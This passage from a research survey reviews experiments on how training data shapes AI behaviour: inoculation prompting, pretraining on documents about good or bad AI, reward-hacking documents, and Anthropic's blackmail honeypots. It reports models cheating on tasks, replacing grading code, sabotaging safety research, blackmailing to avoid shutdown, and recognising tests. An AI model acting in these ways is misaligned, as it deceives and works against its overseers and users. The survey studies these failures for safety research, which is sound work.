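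Anthropic trained a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks, and Marks and colleagues report that it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers then used the technique and explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, the desire for world domination disappeared. The base model and the trained behaviour were the same, and the request changed only what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

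The same reasoning applies to less dramatic training data. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Marks and colleagues warn that training it to say it has no instructions may make it more willing to lie in general. They recommend training it to say instead that it can't reveal its instructions.

This is good evidence against a strict limit of generalisation, because developers can change how a lesson spreads without pretraining a new model. But the technique still relies on what the base model already knows. If the model couldn't distinguish obeying a strange request from sabotaging a user, it would have no basis for learning different things from the two kinds of example. The technique also requires developers to recognise the bad behaviour in their training data. If a model cheats in a way nobody has noticed, developers won't know to ask for it, and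 each success will still be evidence that the assistant cheats.

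## Pretraining on documents about good and bad AI

Inoculation prompting changes what a training example implies about the assistant's character. Pretraining text contains more direct evidence about that character, such as film plots about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly will learn to expect bad behaviour from an AI assistant, and will behave badly when it acts as one. If so, developers could also improve a model's behaviour by adding accounts of AI systems behaving well.

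Two groups tested the hypothesis in early 2026 with documents from the same collection. Tice and colleagues found a large effect that survived post-training. OpenAI found an effect on questions close to the documents but no consistent effect on more realistic tests.

### Four pretraining mixtures

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, which differed only in what their pretraining and midtraining text contained about AI:

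- The unfiltered model had ordinary web text, including the usual discussion of AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI and about hostile non-human minds. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.
- A third model had the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents about AI systems acting badly, which made up about 1% of its tokens.
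- A fourth had the unfiltered text plus about the same amount of text on AI systems acting well.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad action would always serve many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of which listed the options in reverse order. A model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time.

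The researchers based the training documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, the ones that came from articles and podcasts. For each scenario, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents included research papers, news reports, lectures and film plots. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks.

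They also trained versions with the machine-written documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it. These late versions used about 500 million machine-written tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the main ones. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by the same preference training. The table shows how often they chose the bad action. For the last column, the models had a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

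| Text about AI | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad AI, after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
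| Good AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Good AI, after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Filtering reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. Adding good documents reduced them by far more, even though that model still trained on all the unfiltered text. Bad documents spread throughout training raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the textbook scenarios. Guessing would give 50%, so neither the 45% model nor the 51% model had much of a preference on the article scenarios. The late versions provide clearer evidence that documents about bad AI can make a base model choose badly.

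The results on textbook scenarios show that the models did not simply memorise answers. But these scenarios have the same format and author as the others and cover similar risks. In Herd's analogy, they are closer to a new fork of similar design than to a wooden fork seen through a glass table.

Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues midtrained models on about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This was much less effective than midtraining on the documents about high-stakes choices. The stories may have contained too little about AI, or their lessons may have been too different from what the test measured. The documents about good AI also hardly changed the models' scores on a test of broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness.

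### What survived post-training

After identical post-training, the model pretrained on documents about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unfiltered data. This is good evidence that post-training does not always override what a model learned earlier.

However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous instructions, whereas the test scenarios are about deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why some models trained on documents about good AI became slightly worse after post-training. The experiment therefore resembles Anthropic's account of Claude 4, in which the prior from pretraining shaped behaviour that the safety data didn't cover. It is evidence that this kind of post-training generalises only to a limited extent, but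 it can't show whether post-training aimed at deception and the pursuit of power would have removed the difference between the models.

Results from other open models are evidence against the idea that pretraining limits how safe fine-tuning can make a model. With the same system prompt, the finished 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the bad action 7.7% and 13.3% of the time, without pretraining on any of these documents about good and bad AI. Both are much more capable than the study's models and were trained differently, so we can't tell what produced their low rates. But developers can evidently reach such rates without this kind of pretraining.

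Surprisingly, the model with bad documents throughout training ended up better than the unfiltered model, at 21% compared with 34%. If post-training left part of the prior in place, this model should have been the worst of the four. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model represent it clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. That would fit the earlier finding that models pretrained without toxic text can be harder to make safe. But if this explanation is right, we might expect the late versions to improve too, and they ended at about 42%.

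This model may also be unusual. Its rate of bad choices fell sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of bad documents had not changed, and the researchers found no error that would explain it. Their budget allowed only one training run for each mixture. The reported margins of error reflect differences between prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

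Post-training also narrowed the differences between models. Among the versions with documents added after midtraining, the gap between models trained on documents about good AI and those trained on documents about bad AI fell by more than half, from about 73 points to 33. Both stages used a small share of the training tokens. About 500 million machine-written tokens, less than 0.1% of the total, changed the base models' choices almost completely. Post-training used about 0.7% of the total.

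To see whether the remaining differences would last, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. This is evidence against elasticity, at least for this behaviour and this kind of data. It doesn't show that dispositions from pretraining last longer than those from post-training, because the unfiltered model also kept its improvement from post-training.

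The good documents also did not protect against deliberately harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about sport. All four showed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining mixture was consistently more resistant than the others. One model pretrained on good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

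### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the late version of this method on a more capable model. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), trained another on the same number of bad ones, and used neither set for a third copy.

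All three models then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents. The finished models were about equally capable, and they reasoned before answering each test question.

On the scenarios from the original experiment, the model pretrained on documents about good AI did best of the three and the model pretrained on documents about bad AI did worst, as expected. All three models chose well much more often than in the original experiment, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook scenarios.

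The next tests were more like ordinary use. They included real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception, a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and checks of whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules of conduct. On five of the seven chat tests, the model pretrained on documents about good AI and the one pretrained on documents about bad AI scored about the same. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model pretrained without the extra documents.

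OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment, good or bad, may have made the subject more salient to the models. It also mentions that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, in which case the higher scores would not mean better behaviour in real use.

The last tests evaluated the models as agents. Some gave them opportunities to break rules in secret or underperform deliberately. Others set impossible programming problems, which a model can appear to solve only by cheating. The model trained on documents about good AI did best on the tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

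### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two experiments differed in several ways, and the researchers tested some of these differences within their own experiments.

| Difference | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, plus chat and agentic tests | Yes. OpenAI's models differed clearly only on the scenarios. |
| Amount of text | 5.5 billion or about 500 million tokens | 340 million tokens | Partly. Both of the larger amounts worked in the original experiment. |
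| Stage | Throughout training, in midtraining only, or just after it | Between pretraining and post-training | Partly. All three timings worked in the original experiment. |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No | Neither group varied this. |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning, with no safety training | Neither group varied this. |
| Model | 6.9 billion weights, answers at once | Size of o4-mini, reasons first | Neither group varied this. |

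Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. On the tests both groups used, the documents had an effect in the same direction. OpenAI failed to find a consistent effect only on less similar tests. Tice and colleagues did not run agentic tests because their models were not capable enough. Their models might have shown no difference on such tests either.

But this doesn't explain why the gap was smaller even on the shared scenarios. Reasoning training may have weakened the effect, or a more capable model may be better at working out which answer is good, whatever its documents said about AI. Timing is a less likely cause, since late documents worked well in the original experiment. The absolute number of tokens isn't an obvious cause either, since OpenAI used about two thirds as many as the late versions did.

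### Documents about reward hacking

An earlier experiment offers some evidence about post-training, because the researchers tried several kinds on models trained on the same documents. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied how models at Anthropic responded to claims about their own tendencies. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never does it. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

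After training on documents that described Claude as a reward hacker, the largest model hacked 9.1% of the time. The rate was 3.5% after training on documents that described the opposite, and 4.7% for the original model. A separate model, Haiku, changed in the same way. There were exceptions among the smaller models, and some of the tests counted fairly mild behaviour, such as an overenthusiastic product review. A more serious kind of cheating, replacing the code that grades the model's work, remained very rare. Haiku attempted this in 0.09% of cases after training on documents about a reward-hacking Claude, compared with 0.02% for the original.

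The researchers then gave the Haiku models post-training similar to what Anthropic uses for its products. This removed nearly all the increase in deception and in attempts to replace the grading code. Some weaker effects on reward hacking and flattery remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think the difference arises because supervised fine-tuning trains on responses from outside the model, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which the documents have already influenced. They tested the two methods separately, and they expect that using both, as developers normally do, would remove more of the effect.

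Another experiment suggests that a tendency can remain after it stops being visible. The researchers took models that seldom reasoned about how to get a high reward and trained them in a toy environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them started to hack more, but reward-seeking reasoning became much more common in those that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude. This is preliminary evidence from an artificial setting. If the result holds more generally, developers could not rely on a model's behaviour after post-training to predict how it would respond to further training.

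### Is pretraining a minority influence?

The AI Futures Project used the reward-hacking result to argue that self-fulfilling misalignment is unlikely to matter much. It pointed out that post-training had removed most of the effect, and it considered such concentrated documents a stronger intervention than ordinary pretraining text. This is a fair account of the more serious behaviours, but the project gave little weight to the smaller effects that remained and none to the toy experiment.

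Its broader argument starts from how assistants behave. Claude does not act like the Terminator. It seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, an interest absent from most internet text and most fictional robots. Even its faults, such as flattery, often seem to come from what post-training rewarded. These examples show that post-training can strongly shape a model's character in the situations it covers. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, where pretraining should matter most if the ceiling argument is right.

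The group expects reinforcement learning to matter more, citing an estimate that training on reasoning would grow from 1–10% of computing power to about half by 2026. It conceded that it knew of no formal argument that a stage's share of computing power equals its share of influence on values. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that the two shares can be very different, since their documents and their post-training both had much larger effects than their size would suggest.

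In OpenAI's experiments, additional reinforcement learning on mathematics and code affected the chat scores more than the choice of documents did, which fits the group's claim that post-training matters more. The group also fears that training on hard problems will make models pursue success and power, but the scores improved during this training on every chat test except blackmail. This is only weak evidence against that fear, because the amount of training was moderate and the fear concerns much more capable systems.

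The group says that if self-fulfilling misalignment turned out to be serious, developers could remove the worst material or add a million stories about AI systems that cooperate with people. The weak results from rewritten fiction suggest that these stories would have to show AI systems making decisions like the ones developers care about.

### The last documents before post-training

Hidden differences also appear in an experiment on refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights, pretrained on only 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning,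 which taught them to refuse.

At this point the copies were nearly indistinguishable on tests of refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then gave them preference training for helpfulness and measured the refusal that each one lost,

$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. Over three tests, the copy with web pages lost an average of 32.2 points and the copy with safety text lost 24.0. The difference also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the copy with web pages lost 16.9 points of refusal and the other lost 6.1.

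Two models can behave alike after fine-tuning and still differ in how well their good behaviour survives. This supports the idea that pretraining data partly limits how durable that behaviour can be. However, the safety text had to come last. The model lost an average of 36 points when the researchers trained it on the safety text and then on 500 million tokens of filtered web text, compared with 21 when they reversed the order. The protection therefore seems to depend more on recent training than on any permanent effect of pretraining.

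The kind of text also mattered. Documents about how AI systems ought to behave, including OpenAI's published rules and discussions of alignment, gave almost no consistent protection. These documents contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety text probably did not work just by giving models refusal phrases to copy. Tice and colleagues similarly found that their scenario documents, which were closer to the tested behaviour, worked better than rewritten fiction.

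Lu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how much training had come before. When the 500 million tokens amounted to 1% of earlier training, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points. At 0.1% the reduction was 3.0 points, though the results varied too much to be certain of it, and at 0.0125% it was only about 0.5. This could help explain OpenAI's result. OpenAI has not said how much text its model was pretrained on, but if it was 5 trillion tokens, less than for the smaller Olmo 3 model, its 340 million tokens of documents would be 0.007% of the total. The comparison is loose, because Lu and colleagues measured the loss of refusals, while OpenAI measured choices in scenarios and found some effect even with this small amount of documents.

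The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. The two models' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a separate classifier. The surviving effect was a general tendency to refuse, which is only loosely related to good judgment about harm.

### Safety reflections in pretraining

Li and colleagues came close to directly testing whether a disposition lasts longer when it starts in pretraining, with a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split ordinary web documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe", adding a category such as violence to the unsafe labels. They inserted each label after its passage and ended the document at any unsafe label, so the model learned to stop there. The finished model labels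 its own text in the same way while it answers a user.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. One model had the labels in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and another only in fine-tuning. The first recognised 91% of unsafe responses and the second 80%, though the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both resisted harmless fine-tuning well. When they were fine-tuned on harmful answers, the model that had learned the habit only in fine-tuning soon lost it, while the other kept it longer.

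This is some of the best evidence that a disposition can last longer if it starts in pretraining. But the first model was also trained on the habit with far more text, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage came from the timing or the amount of training. A developer might get some of the same advantage by using many more labelled documents after pretraining.

The protection also relied on two measures that only a company controlling its own model can take. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into any new training data and started each response with the marker that introduces a label. Starting the habit in pretraining did not make it permanent. Without these measures, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to about 80% after harmful fine-tuning.

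In the artificial world of drugs and side effects, the labels did help when the model could infer harmful knowledge from harmless text. Adding them to the filtered data reduced the rate of harmful answers from 30.6% to 7.6% when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, and from 43.2% to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on harmless questions did not fall. The model could still have inferred how to cause harm, but it had learned to stop before explaining it.

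### Moving pretrained safety to another model

If pretraining gives a model more durable safety, developers might be able to copy that safety into a model already pretrained in the ordinary way. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Before pretraining SafeLM, its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. SafeLM was the teacher, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size and design.

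The main method was on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's predictions about the student's own text. Training reduces

$$\sum_l D_{\text{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l),$$

where $p_l$ is the student's distribution over next tokens at position $l$ and $q_l$ is the teacher's. Because the student writes the text, the teacher can correct the mistakes that the student actually tends to make. The off-policy version used text that the teacher wrote. The researchers also trained the student on ordinary conversations and safety examples to keep it useful.

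They then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Before arithmetic | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student, with ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student, off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% |
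| Student, on-policy distillation from a teacher with safety post-training only | 1.8% | 15.8% |

On-policy distillation from SafeLM gave the student much of the teacher's resistance. As a control, the student in the last row had the same kind of training from a teacher without safety pretraining, and it gained no resistance. Weak capabilities can't explain the resistance of SafeLM's student, because it remained about as capable as the version with ordinary safety post-training. They may partly explain SafeLM's own safety, since SafeLM does little better than guessing on some general tests.

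The method also worked, though less well, with larger students from another model family. After the arithmetic training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety post-training. Shang and colleagues also had some success with missing knowledge, using one of the *Deep Ignorance* models as the teacher. The student's score on dangerous biology rose by less than a point after arithmetic training and by about 8 points after a standard method for removing knowledge, which started from a slightly lower score.

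These results show that training after pretraining can give a model part of what another model learned in pretraining. This is evidence against the strict claim that a model's own pretraining determines how durable its safety can be. The results don't show that post-training alone could have produced the same durability, because the student needed a teacher whose pretraining was designed for safety, and the prompts came from that teacher's pretraining data.

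The distilled student was also less resistant to harmful training than SafeLM. When the researchers replaced 10% of the arithmetic data with harmful answers, the distilled student complied with 51.0% of harmful requests on a separate test, compared with 57.4% for the student with ordinary safety post-training. At 20% and above, the two students were about equally unsafe. SafeLM complied with only 23.2% of requests at 20%, so most of its protection had not transferred to the distilled student.

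## Anthropic's training of Claude on reasons and principles

Training on documents about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference on OpenAI's more realistic tests. Two months later, Anthropic reported that similar documents had made its models much less likely to blackmail people in simulations, and that a small set of ordinary conversations had also worked. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the blackmail largely to tendencies learned in pretraining and tried several ways of correcting them.

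### The tests that Claude 4 failed

In the best-known test, a model handles a company's email and is instructed to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that someone named Kyle is about to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models blackmailed Kyle, often reasoning that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing their goal. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

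Kutasov and colleagues used three scenarios of this kind, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such scenarios are called honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Anthropic finished pretraining the models in these experiments before it published the scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

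### Why Anthropic blames a gap in its training

Anthropic considered three possible causes: flawed safety data, bad generalisation from other training such as coding, and a gap left by safety training that was nearly all chat. Kutasov and colleagues had to weigh the other two causes before they could blame the gap.

Some of their evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude. They suggest that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in science fiction would, and that the name Claude partly prevents this by bringing back the character that safety training shaped. This is much as the persona selection model would predict. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, and the comparison can't show where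 the other characters' bad behaviour came from. If post-training had taught the model to pursue goals by any means, that habit might also be stronger under an unfamiliar name.

Anthropic also ran a shortened version of its post-training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early. If the training had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen. This is good evidence against flawed safety data as the cause of the misalignment, but weaker evidence against bad generalisation from other training, because the shortened version concentrated on alignment data and didn't test the effect of extensive training on coding.

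The most direct evidence comes from changing the prior. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then gave it the same chat training as a model that had not seen the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. The prior therefore affects what Claude does in situations its chat training did not cover. This doesn't prove that the prior caused the original failures, since the stories could have reduced misbehavior that had another cause.

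### Refusals with reasons

Training on near-copies of the tests was the obvious remedy, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. For this training, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined. Choosing transcripts by the scores of Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. The researchers believe the reward model also judged such situations poorly.

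The researchers then improved the responses by instructing Claude, in its system prompt, to think carefully about the role of AI, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules but let humans make the final decision. They removed this instruction before training, so that the model would learn to respond that way without it. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

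In both sets of responses, the AI rejected the unethical option, but the sets differed in how much it explained. In one response from the first set, an AI that assesses damaged ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses the rival's poor safety record and its own goals, then briefly declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In one response from the second set, an AI sets out its ethical obligations, criticises the measure that will decide its future, and plans to object through proper channels.

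The Bayesian model suggests why the explanations might matter. An AI that thinks sabotage is wrong would refuse to do it, but so would one that expects to get caught. A refusal that gives moral reasons is much more likely to come from the first kind of AI, so it is better evidence of the assistant's character than a refusal without them. However, the instruction also changed which values the responses expressed, so the improvement may not come from the explanations alone.

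According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on very good responses lowers the misalignment rate further if the system prompt includes an instruction to stop at nothing. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because a good response given despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic used such data for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. It may also have done well partly because it recognised the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed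 its internal representations of being in an evaluation.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for data that resembled the tests less. They settled on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval, now that attackers move faster than the analysts. Claude declines to recommend a figure, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

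Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" lowered misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4 as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
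| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the questions | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the responses | not given | 19% |

The model trained on advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other situations.

Nearly all the benefit depended on rewriting the responses. After Claude drafted a response, a new instance of Claude read the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the response to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, so training on conversations about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself.

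Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote these responses itself, so when given the principles, it could already produce the examples that corrected its behaviour. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned. It also shows, as far as the tests can measure, that pretraining did not put the corrected behaviour beyond the reach of fine-tuning.

The advice consisted entirely of chat, yet it improved Claude's behaviour when the model was acting alone with tools. This complicates Anthropic's explanation that the original failures occurred because Claude's safety training was nearly all chat, since more chat should then not have helped much. Better content apparently made up for most of the lack of tool use in the training data.

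The advice was also closer to the honeypot tests than its format suggests, because the tests raised much the same moral question in a setting that was new to the model. To generate the advice, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the problem they wanted to fix, that a model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then derived relevant principles from the constitution and wrote scenarios to test them.

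### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach a base model the constitution as a whole. They generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed it or described Claude acting on it. They trained the model on these documents, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. A collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a large collection with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at the largest size they tried, about 350 million tokens. These experiments started from different models than those in the table, so they don't show that documents work less well than advice.

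The models trained on the documents had the same chat training as those that weren't, so the documents must account for the difference. This supports the second step of the ceiling argument, because what the models learned before chat training strongly affected what they did in a situation the chat training did not cover. But it counts against the argument's conclusion, because the developers changed the prior after pretraining, and did so with little data. For a model with as much pretraining as the smaller Olmo 3, 300 million tokens would be about 0.005% of the pretraining total.

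The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chats. When the researchers turned each document into a user's question and Claude's answer, the model remembered less and invented more. They suggest that a base model is used to learning facts from documents, while answers full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

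A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall also blackmailed less often, and they take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But those models may simply have trained on more documents, which could have improved both their recall and their behaviour. The models also gave different answers depending on whether a question was about Claude's beliefs or "your" beliefs. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

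Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) reduced misalignment by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of the stories described how an AI set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in ordinary difficult conversations. By contrast, Tice and colleagues had little success with classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the AI's reasons, or because they all followed one detailed description of its character. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

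### Reinforcement learning and varied environments

In the experiments on reward hacking, post-training removed most of what the models had learned from the documents. To see whether the same would happen here, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model. One was trained only on general chat and agentic data. The other three were trained on constitution documents first, and then one received the same general data, another received conversations about avoiding harm, and the third received conversations about Claude's values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout, both on the honeypots and on broader assessments.

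However, this reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged. A harder test would use reinforcement learning that rewards success at difficult tasks. OpenAI used this kind of training, and its documents had little lasting effect. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments encouraged cheating.

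The researchers also made the safety environments more varied. In the original environments, a user made a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt or none. They added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts, but left the request unchanged and gave the model no reason to use the tools. Performance on the honeypots then improved slightly faster during training. This supports Anthropic's original explanation to some extent, since just mentioning tools helped safety training carry over to agents. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the change substantially reduced misalignment, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant".

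### Different lessons from the same examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether first training a model on documents can determine what it learns from a fixed set of examples. The documents discuss a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. The model then trains on conversations that show the behaviour. Kutasov helped to supervise this research, so it is not independent of Anthropic's.

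In their simplest experiment, Chloe Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from valuing American things, or from no wider value at all. The researchers trained one copy of a Llama base model with 8 billion weights on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first copy came to prefer more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The documents had less effect without the cheese conversations.

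Bayes' rule shows how the documents and the conversations could reinforce each other. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the assistant values affordability. From the documents, it learns that such an assistant would choose cream cheese 90% of the time, while any other assistant would choose it half the time. Each conversation in which the assistant chooses cream cheese multiplies the odds by 1.8, so five of them raise the odds to about 2 to 1. Without the documents, the model would have nothing to link cream cheese to affordability, and the same conversations would leave the odds at 1 to 9.

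The researchers next applied the method to agentic misalignment, using two open Qwen models with 32 billion weights. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model should be wary of thinking that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges without tools, and some included written reasoning.

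In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later tested the models Chloe Li and colleagues released and found similar rates of misalignment.

| Model | Additional training | Chloe Li and colleagues | Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 68% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3.3% |
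| Qwen3 32B | None | 54% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | Conversations with reasoning | 14% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 7% | 10.7% |

After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 also needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a given misalignment rate. But with 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. For that model and test, enough chat data could substitute for changing the prior.

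With a spec of five bare rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Explaining the values behind the rules lowered the rate of such reasoning in Qwen2.5 from 20% to 2%. Adding detailed sub-rules of the same total length instead lowered it only to 12%. Both changes made the models behave better overall.

### Independent tests

Baines and colleagues had less success with the cheese experiment. They repeated it as closely as they could on six models, training a copy of each on documents about affordability and another on documents about America. To see whether documents and conversations reinforced each other, they measured how strongly each model expressed the value, $T$, with and without the documents ($D$) and the cheese conversations ($C$), and calculated

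$$T(+D,+C) - T(-D,+C) - T(+D,-C) + T(-D,-C).$$

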